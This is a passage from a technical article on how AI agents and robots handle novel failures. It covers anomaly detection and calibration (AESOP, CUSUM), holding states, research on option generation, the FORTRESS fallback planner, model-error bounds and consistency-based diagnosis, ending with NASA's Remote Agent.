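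In practice, the checks are far from independent. A drone flying at one metre per second moves five centimetres between checks, so consecutive images show nearly the same scene and usually fall on the same side of the threshold. In a 20-minute flight, the detector makes 24,000 checks, and about 1,200 exceed the threshold. These might come in six stretches of ten seconds, each caused by one odd-looking object. Six interruptions are much easier to tolerate than hundreds, but the same object can trigger the slow model again as soon as the model dismisses it. Sinha and colleagues suggest that the system could learn from each dismissal.

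The 5% false-alarm rate also holds only while new observations resemble the stored ones. In a driving simulation, the researchers removed from the stored data every route where an anomaly occurred, so that the car was tested on unfamiliar roads. False alarms rose from 5% to 19% of normal observations for the best text-based detector, and to 57% for one that worked directly on images. The image detector was reacting to roads that looked different but weren't dangerous.

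A designer can raise the threshold to reduce false alarms, but the amount of data needed to set it grows quickly. To get one false alarm an hour from independent checks, only one normal check in 72,000 may exceed the threshold, and estimating that threshold takes well over 72,000 normal observations. A higher threshold also misses more real anomalies.

Calibrating on whole runs is usually better. In *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures*, Dubey (2026) takes the highest score in each healthy run and sets the threshold at a quantile of these maxima. At the 95% quantile, about one healthy run in twenty raises a false alarm, however many checks it contains and however strongly they are correlated. This assumes future runs are like the calibration runs. When Dubey calibrated a monitor on one language model and used it on another, the monitor raised false alarms on 75% of healthy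 runs.

Dubey's monitor also accumulates evidence instead of reacting to single readings, using a method called CUSUM:

$$S_t = \max(0,\; S_{t-1} + z_t - \kappa)$$

Here $z_t$ measures how surprising step $t$ is compared with healthy runs, and $\kappa$ is an allowance subtracted at every step. Suppose $\kappa = 1$ and the alarm threshold is 5. A single reading of 3 raises the total from 0 to 2, and two ordinary readings of 0 bring it back to 0. A single reading of 1.5 would not stand out, but if the readings stay at 1.5, the total grows by 0.5 a step and reaches 5 after ten steps. This method is slower to detect sudden failures. If the readings jump to 3 and stay there, the total passes 5 at the third step, whereas a monitor that reacted to any single reading above 2 would raise the alarm at the first.

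AESOP is designed so that a false alarm only slows flight for a few seconds. This makes a sensitive detector practical, provided that the system has somewhere safe to wait.

### Somewhere safe for a software agent to wait

For a software agent, the analogue of a control invariant region is a holding state, in which the agent can remain for a while without making matters worse. Sinha and colleagues tested only robots.

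An agent that edits files on a separate copy is nearly always in a holding state. If it stops, nobody depends on the half-finished edits, and it can return to an earlier version. Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, tried to reconstruct the working environments of coding agents by rerunning the recorded commands. Of 94 runs, 70 replayed exactly, and the rest printed values that changed between runs. Saving a snapshot is safer than replaying commands, but neither can undo effects outside the environment, such as an e-mail the agent has already sent.

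A good holding state is harder to find for a running service. In the earlier example, the server agent meets a full disk and an expired backup password, and the old backups are the only copies left. A reasonable holding state is to delete nothing, refuse new orders and let customers see existing ones. This protects the data, but the company loses sales while the agent decides.

If the disk still has 40 gigabytes free and is filling at 2 gigabytes a minute, the agent has 20 minutes before it is full. That is plenty of time for a language model to write out its reasoning, but perhaps too little for a person to wake up and log in. The holding state has to last longer than the decision takes, just as AESOP's shared stretch has to cover $K$ steps. If the decision requires a human, $K$ grows from seconds to an hour. The agent's first action might therefore be to gain time, for example by moving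 unimportant log files to another disk.

Stopping can itself cause damage. An agent that stops halfway through moving customer records to a new database may leave half of them in each, so neither the old application nor the new one works. It has to continue to the next point where the data is consistent or return to the last one. The agent should identify such points before it starts, and before any step it can't undo, it should check that it will still be able to reach one afterwards. AESOP's controller enforces a similar rule at every time step.

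In *SHIELDA*, Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2025) list "stopping too early" among 36 kinds of exception collected from 55 studies of agents. Their system classifies an exception and then applies a response prepared for that class, so it is closer to a checklist than to a decision procedure. This is a weakness against novel failures, because a classifier with a fixed list may assign an unforeseen failure to the nearest existing class. They tested the system in a single case study.

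### Detecting agent failures during a run

Unlike AESOP, most of the recent monitors for language-model agents are designed to predict whether a run will fail, in a new way or a familiar one. *PrefixGuard* (2026) proposes training a monitor on earlier runs labelled only as successes or failures. *Sentry* (2026) gives a language model the agent's recent steps and a fixed list of failure types, including repeated actions and unsupported assumptions.

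In *Doomed from the Start*, Ruan, Huang and colleagues (2026) claim that a failure is often predictable after the first round of interaction. They train simple classifiers, called probes, on the language model's internal activations and stop runs that the probes predict will fail. They calibrate the repeated checks together so that a chosen share of the runs that would have succeeded passes every check. With that share set at 90%, their method saved 1.5 to 8.8 times as much computation as the best single check.

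*Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues, 2026) gives a good reason to distrust published results on predicting agent failure. Researchers usually score predictors by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen failed run gets a higher risk score than a randomly chosen successful one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than a coin toss, and published scores are often 0.85 to 0.94.

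But a predictor can score well by recognising hard tasks. In one example, an agent attempts two programming tasks ten times each, and succeeds nine times on the first and once on the second. A predictor that never looks at the runs gives every attempt at the first task a risk of 0.1 and every attempt at the second a risk of 0.9. There are 100 ways to pair one of the ten failures with one of the ten successes. The predictor ranks 81 pairs correctly and one wrongly, and ties on the 18 pairs that come from the same task. Counting each tie as half, its AUROC is

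$$\frac{81 + 18/2}{100} = 0.90$$

It does no better than chance when comparing two attempts at the same task. An agent already at work needs this comparison to know whether its current attempt is going wrong.

When Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues compared only runs of the same task by the same model, early warnings were little or no better than chance, with AUROCs of about 0.50 to 0.55. Their own probes of internal activations averaged about 0.51 on two open models. They didn't test Ruan and colleagues' probes in the environments those probes were built for, so the disagreement isn't settled, but those who claim early detection now have the burden of proof.

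In the same data, warnings improved as a run went on, at least for the weaker agents, but by then the agent may already have done the damage. Stronger models' failures were also harder to predict. Across 17 models, the AUROC was 0.83 for the weakest and below 0.5 for the two strongest. This may be because weak agents fail visibly, by looping or repeating errors, while the remaining failures of strong agents look much like competent work.

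The researchers also replayed recorded runs under a fixed computing budget to find how accurate a monitor must be to justify stopping runs early. Stopping suspicious runs helped only once the monitor's AUROC reached roughly 0.84 to 0.93. With the existing monitor, a policy of only stopping runs solved 17 to 49 fewer of the 250 tasks than a policy of using the budget on the more promising tasks. Pausing a run sacrifices less than abandoning it, so a less accurate alarm might be good enough to start a decision procedure, though hardly one close to chance.

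An alarm can also be correct but come too late. Shen and colleagues restarted coding agents many times from successive points in 47 failed runs and measured how often the agents still succeeded. They defined the point of no return as the step from which they could be 95% confident that the chance of success was below 15%. They then asked four language models to mark the first mistake in each run. Of the 162 steps marked, 43 came after the point of no return.

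An agent may adopt a wrong diagnosis well before the first error message, and a monitor that waits for the message will miss the moment when a decision procedure could have helped. Language models aren't reliable at finding that moment, and the two newest models used as judges also reported mistakes in eight of ten runs that had succeeded. Measuring the moment directly took 331 restarts per failed run, which is practical for research but not during an emergency.

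Simple checks of specific facts look more promising. Dubey's checks recalculate a total from the data the agent received and confirm that the agent made every required tool call. On the same set of runs, together they caught 96% of failures with no false alarms in 63 healthy runs, while the statistical monitor caught 54% and raised false alarms on 17%.

Detecting failures also helped agents recover from them. Returning a failed run to an earlier point and telling the agent which check it had failed rescued 45% of failures, while simply trying again rescued 16%. But these tasks were small, and the checks work only because somebody knew beforehand what conditions a correct answer must meet. Such checks can sometimes detect a novel failure, but they can't determine how to respond to it.

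### Failures that look familiar

The payment agent from earlier sees a timeout, which has almost always meant a busy network, and prepares to retry. The timeout closely resembles thousands of ordinary ones, so a monitor like AESOP's would give it a low anomaly score. Asking the agent how confident it is probably wouldn't help either, because the same resemblance makes the agent confident.

Sinha and colleagues found the same difficulty in simpler forms. In the air-taxi scenarios, a "swarming flock of birds" was an anomaly, but a detector could mistake it for the harmless "flying bird" in its stored data. In the driving simulation, the car came across a picture of a stop sign on a billboard. The software that described the scene often labelled real stop signs as images of stop signs too, so the descriptions barely differed, and the best text-based detector reached only 70% accuracy. It reached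 94% with corrected descriptions, so most of the errors came from the descriptions, and a better detector could not have fixed them.

The same is true of software agents. Dubey's statistical monitors caught only one of three invented figures in runs where nobody had planted an error, and a false but plausible number did not show in the agent's behaviour. Catching such errors requires an outside reference, such as the data the agent should have taken the figure from. More background knowledge doesn't necessarily help, since some of the models' errors in AeroCopilotBench, a test covered later, came from general aviation knowledge.

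An agent could instead start the procedure whenever it is about to do something that is hard to undo, such as paying a supplier or deleting a backup, even if the situation seems familiar. The agent could also state what it expects to observe if its diagnosis is right. For example, if it thinks a payment failed because the network was busy, it would expect the supplier's account to show no payment, and it can check this before it retries.

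Neither rule requires the agent to notice that anything is new. But both would slow down routine work, and somebody still has to decide which actions are serious enough to check. Because the list of such actions is written in advance, it may leave out one that turns out to be serious.

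## Generating options, and what gets left out

Once an agent has noticed a failure and reached a state where it can wait, it has to think of something to do. The pilots' procedures include a step for listing options but no method for finding them. This is a serious gap because the later steps can only choose among the options listed. An agent can predict and compare carefully and still end up with the best of several bad options.

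Suppose the server agent with the full disk lists three options: delete the oldest backups, delete the largest ones, or delete every second one. Each would destroy the only copies of some orders, so the agent would lose data even if it compared the options perfectly. The list leaves out an option that would lose nothing, which is to renew the expired password and make a fresh backup on another machine before deleting anything.

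### How options come to mind

A person could cook thousands of dishes tonight, but only a few come to mind. Morris, Phillips and colleagues, in *Generating options and choosing between them rely on distinct forms of value*, ran nine experiments with 3,972 US residents to find out which options come to mind. They proposed that cached values, learned from past experience, bring a few options to mind, and that people then choose among them by working out the value of each in the present situation.

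In the first experiment, participants imagined that they had just had dental surgery and that their doctor had told them to avoid food that was moist, had seeds or needed too much chewing. They had 30 seconds to decide what to cook for dinner. Afterwards they listed up to eight dishes that had crossed their minds, including any they had rejected at once. They then rated each dish from 1 to 7 for how much they liked it in general and for how good it would be that evening. The researchers analysed the answers of 185 people.

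As the researchers intended, the odd restrictions separated general liking from suitability that evening, and the two ratings had a correlation of only 0.07. Of the dishes that came to mind, 66% scored above the midpoint for general liking and 13% below it. For suitability, 49% scored above the midpoint and 33% below, so about a third of the dishes people thought of were poor choices for someone with those restrictions. But of the dishes they chose, 85% scored above the midpoint for suitability and only 3% below.

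Participants had to remember what they had considered, and the researchers could not know which suitable dishes participants had failed to think of. A later experiment avoided the second problem by using the twelve months as the options. Participants first learned that each month was worth between 1 and 12 points, which the researchers had assigned at random. They then had to name a month whose third letter comes late in the alphabet, knowing that the points were now irrelevant. Months worth more points still came to mind more often. The effect was modest. The coefficient Morris and colleagues report implies that the odds of thinking of the highest-value month were about 1.4 times the odds for the lowest-value month. After a month came to mind, its points had no detectable influence on whether the participant chose it.

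The tendency is hard to reverse. When the researchers asked people which dinner they would least like somebody to cook for them, dishes they liked kept coming to mind, over six times as often as disliked dishes did for people choosing a favourite. This may be partly because people know more dishes they like than dishes they don't. The effect was smaller in a version that used months instead of dishes, where this explanation doesn't apply, and was significant in only one of two rounds of data.

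Thinking of options this way usually saves effort. Morris and colleagues simulated an agent with 1,000 possible actions and a budget of 1,025 units of time. Evaluating an action for the present situation costs 1 unit and carrying it out costs 25, so an agent that considers $K$ actions each time can make

$$\frac{1025}{K + 25}$$

decisions. If it evaluates all 1,000, it makes one excellent decision. If it skips evaluation and acts on cached values alone, it makes 41 mediocre ones. With $K = 10$, it makes 29. When cached values were an imperfect guide to the present situation, the agent earned most by considering between 2 and 12 actions, starting with those that had the highest cached values.

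However, the simulation left out decisions that a person makes only once, and a novel failure is more like those than like a routine choice such as what to eat for dinner. When there were only 20 possible actions and carrying one out took a lot of resources, evaluating all of them did nearly as well as considering a few. An agent facing a serious failure can therefore justify a longer list of options than it would need for routine work.

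These experiments did not involve failing machines, but we can reasonably infer a danger from them. Cached values come from past situations and may no longer hold in a novel failure. The server agent thinks of deleting old backups because that has nearly always fixed a full disk. If the agent evaluates the idea properly, it will reject it, just as the participants rejected crunchy or seedy food, but rejecting it doesn't produce a better option. Applying this to a language model also requires assuming that its first suggestions reflect what has usually worked in similar-looking cases.

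### Good options that nobody recalls

People can also fail to think of an option they would have preferred. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Retrieval-constrained valuation*, measured how much this changes people's choices. They asked 2,811 participants to choose within categories such as fast-food chains, fish and running shoes. Some saw a menu and others had to think of the options themselves. Without a menu, people chose McDonald's, salmon and apples more often. The items chosen more often without a menu were mostly those that a separate group had recalled easily when asked to list as many items in each category as they could.

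The researchers' model combines recall and preference:

$$P(i) \propto \sum_m P(m)\,P(i \mid m)$$

Here $m$ is a set of options that a person might recall, $P(m)$ is the probability of recalling exactly that set, and $P(i \mid m)$ is the probability of choosing option $i$ from it. For example, suppose a person would choose B 70% of the time when offered both A and B. Without a menu, the person always recalls A but recalls B only half the time. The chance of choosing B is then $0.5 \times 0.7 = 35\%$, so the person usually chooses A despite preferring B.

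The model accounted for 94% of the variation in how often people chose each item without a menu, averaged over the six categories. Preference alone accounted for 69%, and a model in which people take the first item they recall accounted for 22%. The 94% figure is impressive because the researchers did not fit the model to these choices.

Zhang and colleagues explain recall by associations between concepts, whereas Morris and colleagues give cached value a large role. Both could be right, since popular brands are also easy to recall. But recalling the name of a fast-food chain is much simpler than inventing a course of action, such as steering an airliner with its throttles. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that options that combine ideas creatively to suit a particular situation may depend on other mental processes.

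### How much people miss

Charles Gettys and his colleagues at the University of Oklahoma found that students asked to devise actions for a problem rarely listed all those worth considering. Substantial payments did not increase the number or improve the quality of their ideas. In *Ability and Expertise in Act Generation*, Engelmann and Gettys (1983) then tested whether people who know a problem well do better. They asked 12 graduate students in psychology how their own department could keep attracting talented and motivated graduate students. The participants had unlimited time, and when they said they had run out of ideas, the experimenter asked them to continue. They then had a week to think of more.

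The graduate students listed an average of 26 different actions each, with a range from 11 to 63. In an earlier study, non-experts working on a different problem averaged 12. But when the researchers pooled the graduate students' lists and removed duplicates, 180 actions remained. The average student had thought of about 14% of these, and the most prolific had thought of 35%. More participants would presumably have added more actions.

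Many of the missing actions mattered little. Ten of the twelve people thought of giving students more money, which later received the highest rating, and everyone listed several good actions. Still, the other two missed it, even though they had unlimited time and dealt with the problem every day.

The graduate students' advantage may not have come from knowing the subject. They also did better than undergraduates on a problem outside their field, and they scored about twice as high on a test of thinking up unusual uses for things. Engelmann and Gettys also cite earlier research in which car mechanics, asked for possible explanations in their own field, missed nearly as many as people without their training. An AI agent with a lot of technical knowledge might likewise be poor at listing ways to use it.

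### When the first idea is the best one

Research on experts seems to contradict these results. In Klein's recognition-primed model, experts act on the first option that seems workable, which makes sense only if their first options are usually good. *Characteristics of Skilled Option Generation in Chess* (Klein, Wolf and colleagues, 1995) studied chess, where this is easy to check because grandmasters and chess programs can score any move. Johnson and Raab (2003) proposed a "take the first" rule, which predicts that experienced people decide better when they generate only a few options and pick the first.

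*Intuitive Choices in Chess Option-Generation are Task and Expertise Dependent* (Raab, Klenk and colleagues, 2026) repeated an earlier experiment with 34 players, some of them grandmasters. In the earlier experiment, players listed about three moves per position, and move quality fell from the first to the second to the third. They often chose the first one.

The new experiment used the same four positions with 92 players who generally had lower ratings. For each position, players had 15 seconds to choose a move, 45 seconds to add other candidates, and then four minutes to calculate and choose the best. They kept their first move only 37% of the time, and it was not significantly better than the later ones. Raab and colleagues conclude that people can rely on their first option only at higher levels of expertise. However, the experiment used only four positions, and stronger players tended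 to list more moves, contrary to the prediction that they would list fewer.

Experts' first ideas can be their best even though people miss most of the options. The chess experiments compared a player's first move with that player's later moves, while Engelmann and Gettys compared each person's list with everything the group could think of. A player's first move can be the best of the three she considered even if a better one never occurred to her.

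The two kinds of research also differ in how well past experience fits the problem. The rules of chess never change, so a grandmaster's sense of what usually works is a good guide to a new position. In Morris and colleagues' simulation, when cached values matched the present situation perfectly, the agent did best by taking the top option without evaluating any. Considering several options helped only when the match was imperfect. Past experience is likely to fit a novel failure poorly, even for experts. An agent's record of being right on its first idea for hundreds of routine faults is therefore weak evidence that its first idea will be right for a novel one.

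### Five ideas or five versions of one

A longer list helps only if its options can succeed when the others fail. Suppose each proposal has a 30% chance of working. If five proposals succeed or fail independently, the probability that at least one works is

$$1 - 0.7^5 = 83\%$$

If the five proposals are versions of one idea, so that they all work or all fail, the probability that at least one works stays at 30%. If they are based on two independent ideas, it rises to $1 - 0.7^2 = 51\%$. The number of separate ideas therefore matters much more than the number of proposals.

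Even 83% is optimistic if later ideas are worse than earlier ones. If the five proposals have a 30%, 20%, 10%, 5% and 5% chance of working, the probability that at least one works is 55%, and the last two add only about five percentage points. The agent also has to pick a workable option from the list, which a later section covers.

A language model that answers the same request five times draws on the same training each time, so its proposals are unlikely to be independent. A list printed by Ganai, Sinha and colleagues (2025) in *Real-Time Out-of-Distribution Failure Prevention via Multi-Modal Reasoning* gives a small illustration. They asked Llama 4 Scout, a language model from Meta, for at least 50 external failures that a drone might encounter over a city. Their request included five examples, and the model's first five answers repeated them, with one slightly shortened. The list also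 has separate entries for power lines, high-voltage lines, overhead wires and telephone lines. Asking for many items did produce some variety, from sandstorms to riots, but the list contains far fewer than 50 distinct ideas. This is a single answer from a model that is now old, and it lists dangers instead of actions.

It seems better to have an agent write what must be true for each proposal to work than to tell it to make its proposals as different as possible, since it might then vary only the wording. All three of the server agent's proposals require some of the old backups to be expendable, so they should count as one idea and the agent should keep looking.

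### FORTRESS

Ganai and colleagues built FORTRESS, a four-step procedure that finds its own destinations, whereas AESOP had to choose from a list.

1. **Strategies.** The designers describe in words the kind of place where the robot could take refuge, such as "empty flat roofs" for a drone.
2. **Locations.** A vision-language model, which interprets images and text together, marks matching points in the camera image. The system converts them to coordinates. Because this takes about six seconds, the drone does it during normal flight and stores the results.
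3. **Dangers.** Another model lists types of failure to expect, such as "Near Human" or "High Temperature". The system prepares a test for each one.
4. **Paths.** After an alarm, a planner looks for a path to a stored location that avoids obstacles and anything that fails a danger test. This takes a little over a second. If it finds no safe path, it tries other locations and strategies.

The danger tests use embeddings, as AESOP's detector does. The system measures the distance between a description and a failure type as 1 minus their cosine similarity, and treats the described place as dangerous if the distance is below a threshold. The designers set the threshold so that a chosen share of descriptions known to be safe lie at least that far from the failure type. For example, the test for worker injury classifies a ladder as safe but a person standing on a ladder as dangerous.

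Screening was necessary because the vision-language model proposed some unsafe locations. When asked for empty roofs, it also marked points near people and cars, and spots so tight that landing there would need complicated manoeuvres. With screening, FORTRESS produced a safe plan in over 90% of simulated cases where the drone had to land on a roof. In the rest, every roof had hazards. A cruder system that stayed four metres from every detected object often found no path, so too much caution can also leave an agent without options.

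The danger tests are less reliable than they appeared in the simulation. Ganai and colleagues measured them by balanced accuracy. This is the average of two shares: the dangerous descriptions a test catches and the safe ones it passes. They used written scenarios for boats and cars, and data from ANYmal, a four-legged robot that explored a room under construction. The table compares three embedding models with asking o3-mini, a reasoning model from OpenAI, whether each scene was safe.

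| Method | Boats | Cars | ANYmal robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| FORTRESS with Voyage AI embeddings | 0.97 | 0.89 | 0.73 |
| FORTRESS with Qwen2 embeddings | 0.72 | 0.78 | 0.90 |
| FORTRESS with OpenAI embeddings | 0.81 | 0.90 | 0.66 |
| Asking o3-mini directly | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.87 |

On the robot's data, balanced accuracy ran from 0.66 to 0.90 depending on the embedding model. Qwen2 did best there but was the worst of the three on both sets of written scenarios. A designer who had used those scenarios to choose an embedding model would have picked one of the other two, and o3-mini would have done better than either on the robot's data. With the OpenAI embeddings, the tests missed about half of the dangerous descriptions. The advantage of FORTRESS is its speed. One danger test takes about a hundredth of a second, while o3-mini needs around three seconds per scene, which is far too slow for a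 planner that has to check many points along a path.

FORTRESS also automates only part of the search for options. Its designers write the strategies by hand, and the system finds new places to carry them out. In the main simulation and on the real drone, the only strategy was landing on a roof.

The list of dangers can also have gaps. Ganai and colleagues argue that most dangerous scenes, though they differ in detail, belong to a limited number of broad types. Their results give this some support, because detection on written drone scenarios generally improved and then levelled off as they increased the number of failure types from one to 50. But the test scenarios contain only dangers that somebody thought to write down, so detection can level off even when the list is incomplete.

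### Widening the list

The evidence for methods of finding more options is mostly indirect, but several follow from the research above.

An agent can start from the objective instead of the fault. "How do I fix a full disk?" has a familiar answer, but "How can the company keep taking orders without losing any data?" brings other actions to mind, such as sending new orders to another server or adding storage. Morris and colleagues found some evidence that people can search this way. How much people liked a dish in general had more influence on whether they thought of it, but its suitability for the restrictions had some influence too. The researchers suggest that this came from searching memory for foods with the right properties. The method works less well when memory isn't organised by the property in question, as when people try to recall the months whose third letter is near the end of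 the alphabet.

Another method is to list the assumptions behind the obvious option and then drop them one at a time. An agent that plans to delete the oldest backups is assuming that newer ones exist, that the space must come from this disk, and that it has to solve the problem alone. If it drops the first assumption, it will want to make a new backup before deleting anything. If it drops the second, it can move files elsewhere, and if it drops the third, it can call the administrator. On flight 232, the assumption to drop was that pilots steer an aircraft with its control surfaces. That is easy to see afterwards, but an agent may not notice an assumption it is making, especially one that has always been true.

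Separate proposers can help because people leave out different things. In Engelmann and Gettys's experiment, twelve people together had about seven times as many ideas as the average participant. Five copies of one language model would probably gain much less, since they are likely to leave out the same things. It should help to use different models, or to give each copy a different part of the problem, and to keep them from seeing one another's lists until they have finished. Somebody then has to sort the combined list, and an agent whose disk will fill in 20 minutes may not have time. The graduate students' 180 actions needed a round of sorting just to select the best 60.

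Asking the same proposer again may also be worthwhile. Earlier research had shown that people could produce more after they said they were finished, so Engelmann and Gettys asked their participants to continue. But in the week after the first session, participants added an average of only 2.3 actions.

Finally, an agent can add three options to every list by default: waiting, probing (taking a small action to learn more) and handing the decision to a person. They are useful in a novel failure because they don't depend on a correct diagnosis. Including them by default may also help because an agent trained mainly to finish tasks may seldom propose them unprompted, if it tends to suggest what has usually earned reward. In Ganai and colleagues' FORTRESS, a robot can similarly use a refuge to wait for a danger to pass, reassess its surroundings or receive human help.

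None of the three is automatically safe. Waiting is only as safe as the holding state, and a badly chosen probe can do damage. The payment agent, for instance, could treat its retry as a probe and pay the supplier twice. Handing over takes time, so the server agent should message the administrator before it works through the rest of its list. If nobody has replied when the disk is nearly full, it will need one of the other options.

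## Predicting what each option would do

At the risks and benefits step of FOR-DEC, a crew needs some idea of what each option would lead to. An agent that has never tried an option can often predict the result from a model of its environment.

Such a model takes a description of the present state and an action, and predicts the next state. The agent can feed that prediction back in with another action, and repeat this up to a number of steps called the horizon. Finally, it assigns the last predicted state a value, which is a number for how good that state would be.

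The server agent's disk, as before, has 40 gigabytes free and is filling at 2 gigabytes a minute. Before deleting any old backups, the agent wants to renew the expired password, which takes two minutes, and copy the 300-gigabyte database to another machine at 10 gigabytes a minute. The copy would finish after 32 minutes, but the disk would be full after 20. If the agent first moves 60 gigabytes of log files to the other machine, which takes six minutes, free space rises to 88 gigabytes. The copy then finishes at minute 38 with 24 gigabytes to spare. The agent may never have done these steps in this order, but it can predict which plan will work because it knows how long each step takes and how fast the disk is filling.

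A planning loop puts this into a fixed form:

```
observe the current state
repeat until the goal is reached or a person takes over:
    for each option:
        predicted = current state
        for each action in the option, up to the horizon:
            predicted = model(predicted, action)
        score of the option = value(predicted)
    carry out only the first action of the best-scoring option
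    observe the new current state
    if it differs clearly from the prediction, revise the model
```

The agent carries out one action at a time so that it can replan from what happened. If the link to the other machine runs at only 4 gigabytes a minute, moving the log files takes 15 minutes instead of six. The agent then calculates that the database copy will take 75 minutes but the 70 gigabytes of free space will last only 35 minutes, so it can stop taking new orders before the disk fills. AESOP similarly recomputed its recovery routes at every time step, and both AESOP and FORTRESS relied on a model of how the drone flies.

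A novel failure may have made the model used to predict each option's effects wrong. The DC-10 crew knew very well how the aircraft responded to the control column, but that knowledge no longer applied once the hydraulic fluid had drained away.

### How small errors add up

If each one-step prediction has a 95% chance of being right, errors are independent and nothing corrects them, the chance that ten predictions in a row are all right is

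$$0.95^{10} \approx 60\%$$

The standard result on this subject is the simulation lemma, which limits how far a predicted value can be from the true one when the model's one-step errors are small. *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) credits Kearns and Singh (2002) with the first proof. *Predict the Reward, Not the World* (2026) contains a simple version for a fixed horizon:

$$|\hat q - Q| \le \varepsilon_{\text{eval}} + \min\{1,\; H\varepsilon_{\text{sim}}\}$$

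Here $Q$ is an option's true expected value, $\hat q$ is its predicted value and $H$ is the horizon. The term $\varepsilon_{\text{eval}}$ is the average error in valuing the final states. The one-step error $\varepsilon_{\text{sim}}$ is a total variation distance, which is the largest difference, over all events, between an event's probability under the model and its true probability.

The bound assumes that the one-step error is at most $\varepsilon_{\text{sim}}$ for every state and action. It also assumes that the prediction starts from the true state and that only the final state counts, with a value between 0 and 1.

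This holds because the real and predicted sequences start in the same state and diverge with probability at most $\varepsilon_{\text{sim}}$ at each step, so the probability that they have diverged after $H$ steps is at most $H\varepsilon_{\text{sim}}$. The final state can differ only if they have diverged, and the value is then wrong by at most 1.

With a 5% error per step over ten steps, the bound allows an error of 0.5, while the calculation above gives a 0.4 chance of going wrong. The bound is looser because it counts a sequence that goes wrong twice as two failures. *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma* (Lobel, 2024) shows that the usual versions of the lemma are loose for a similar reason and derives a version that can't be tightened further.

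Prediction errors matter mainly when they make the agent pick the wrong option. If every predicted value is within $\varepsilon$ of the true value, the option with the highest prediction is at most $2\varepsilon$ worse than the best one. On a scale from 0 to 1, this bound guarantees nothing if $\varepsilon$ is 0.5. With a 1% one-step error, five steps and perfect valuation, $\varepsilon$ is 0.05, so the agent is sure to pick the best option if that option's true value is more than 0.10 above the second-best. Short plans from an accurate model are therefore much more useful than long plans from a mediocre one.

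Researchers disagree about how fast the error accumulates. The 2022 survey says it grows with the square of the horizon and gives this as the reason some systems predict fewer than ten steps ahead. *A Note on Loss Functions and Error Compounding in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2024) says the growth is linear, and that this is generally the best one can hope for.

Much of this difference comes from how they express the error. If every step can earn one point, instead of only the last, a 5% one-step error over ten steps gives a bound of

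$$0.05 + 0.10 + \dots + 0.50 = 2.75$$

points. This sum grows with the square of the horizon, but as a share of the ten available points it grows only linearly.

*A Note on Loss Functions and Error Compounding in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* attributes more of the problem to the one-step error, which often fails to meet the theory's requirements. For example, if free space is certain to be 88.0 gigabytes and a model predicts 88.1, the total variation distance is 1, the worst possible, even though the mistake is harmless. In such cases, the bound can be far too pessimistic.

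An estimate of a model's accuracy based on past data is more likely to be too optimistic in a novel failure. A model may be right 95% of the time on past data and still be wrong every time about the component that has just broken. *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* gives an error bound that uses the model's average error over past data and adds a second term for how much the new behaviour differs from the behaviour that produced the data. This term is large when an agent tries something it has never done.

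Prediction errors are also not independent when they have the same cause. Replanning corrects the agent's view of the current state, but if the agent keeps the same false assumption, it will make the same mistake at the next step, so it has to find the assumption.

### Diagnosis as repair of the model

In 1987 Raymond Reiter, and separately Johan de Kleer and Brian Williams, published methods for finding faulty components by logic, an approach usually called consistency-based diagnosis. The designer describes how each component behaves when it works, and the software searches for the smallest sets of components whose failure would make the description agree with the observations.

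Imagine a company that sells in euros and dollars. It has three relevant components:

- A rate service (R) supplies today's exchange rate, 1.10 dollars to the euro.
- A web shop (W) multiplies each price by that rate and displays it.
- An invoicing program (V) multiplies the same price by the same rate and bills the customer.

A customer orders goods for 100 euros. The shop displays 110 dollars, but the invoice is for 120. The agent can't see which exchange rate the service sent.

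If R and V both worked, the invoice would be for 110 dollars, so at least one of them is faulty. A set of components that cannot all be working is called a conflict set. W and V form another, because if both worked they would use the same rate and produce the same amount.

A diagnosis has to include at least one component from every conflict set. V alone is enough because it belongs to both sets. R and W together are also enough. The service may have sent a rate of 1.20, and the shop may have made an error that happened to produce the correct price. R alone isn't enough, because it isn't in the conflict set that contains W and V. *Local Diagnosis* explains Reiter's theorem that the minimal sets found this way are exactly the minimal diagnoses.

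In the notation of *From Causes for Database Queries to Repairs and Model-Based Diagnosis and Back* (2015), a diagnosis is a smallest set $\Delta$ of components for which

$$SD \cup OBS \cup \{\neg Ab(c) : c \notin \Delta\} \cup \{Ab(c) : c \in \Delta\}$$

is consistent. $SD$ is the description of the system, $OBS$ the observations, and $Ab(c)$ the statement that component $c$ is abnormal.

If each component fails independently 1% of the time, a fault in V alone is about 99 times as probable as faults in R and W together. The second diagnosis also requires a coincidence, which makes it even less likely. But the agent shouldn't discard it, because its consequences are different. If only V is faulty, the company can keep the shop open and stop sending invoices, but if R and W are faulty, the next displayed price may be wrong too.

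The designer can also describe how components fail. Suppose the known faults are that R sends yesterday's rate of 1.20, W displays nothing, and V doubles the amount. No combination of working components and known faults produces 110 dollars in the shop and 120 on the invoice, so software limited to these faults would return no diagnosis.

The designer can fix this by giving every component an additional mode, "unknown fault", which places no restriction on what the component does. The agent can then diagnose V with an unknown fault, and so locate a failure that nobody described in advance, which a checklist can't help with. But the unknown fault mode gives no predictions, so the agent learns that it should plan without V, but not what V will do if it keeps running. Because an unknown fault can explain any observation, the designer also has to give it a low prior probability, or the software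 will rank it above better explanations.

The method has practical limits. The number of possible combinations of working and faulty components grows from eight with three components to over a billion with thirty. Conflict sets avoid the need to check them all, but *DynamicHS* (2020) notes that even one consistency check is often computationally hard. Reiter's theory deals mainly with static systems. *A More General Theory of Diagnosis from First Principles* (Grastien, Haslum and Thiébaux, 2023) extends it to other kinds of system, but the search space may be infinite. If the description leaves out the component that caused the failure, such as a second program that edits invoices, the software will attribute the failure to one of the listed components.

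### Remote Agent

In May 1999 NASA let a program called Remote Agent operate the Deep Space 1 probe for several days. The program combined planning with this kind of diagnosis. *Remote Agent Experiment* (Bernard, Dorais and colleagues, 2000) describes its three parts. A planner turned goals, such as photographing asteroids for navigation, into a schedule of tasks. An executive broke the tasks down into commands. A diagnosis program called Livingstone tracked the commands and sensor readings to infer the state of each component.

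Livingstone accepted only combinations of component states that were consistent with the sensor readings, so it didn't need a sensor on every component. When it found a fault, it used the same model to look for a repair or workaround that would let the plan continue. For more serious faults, the planner made a new plan while the spacecraft waited in a safe holding state.

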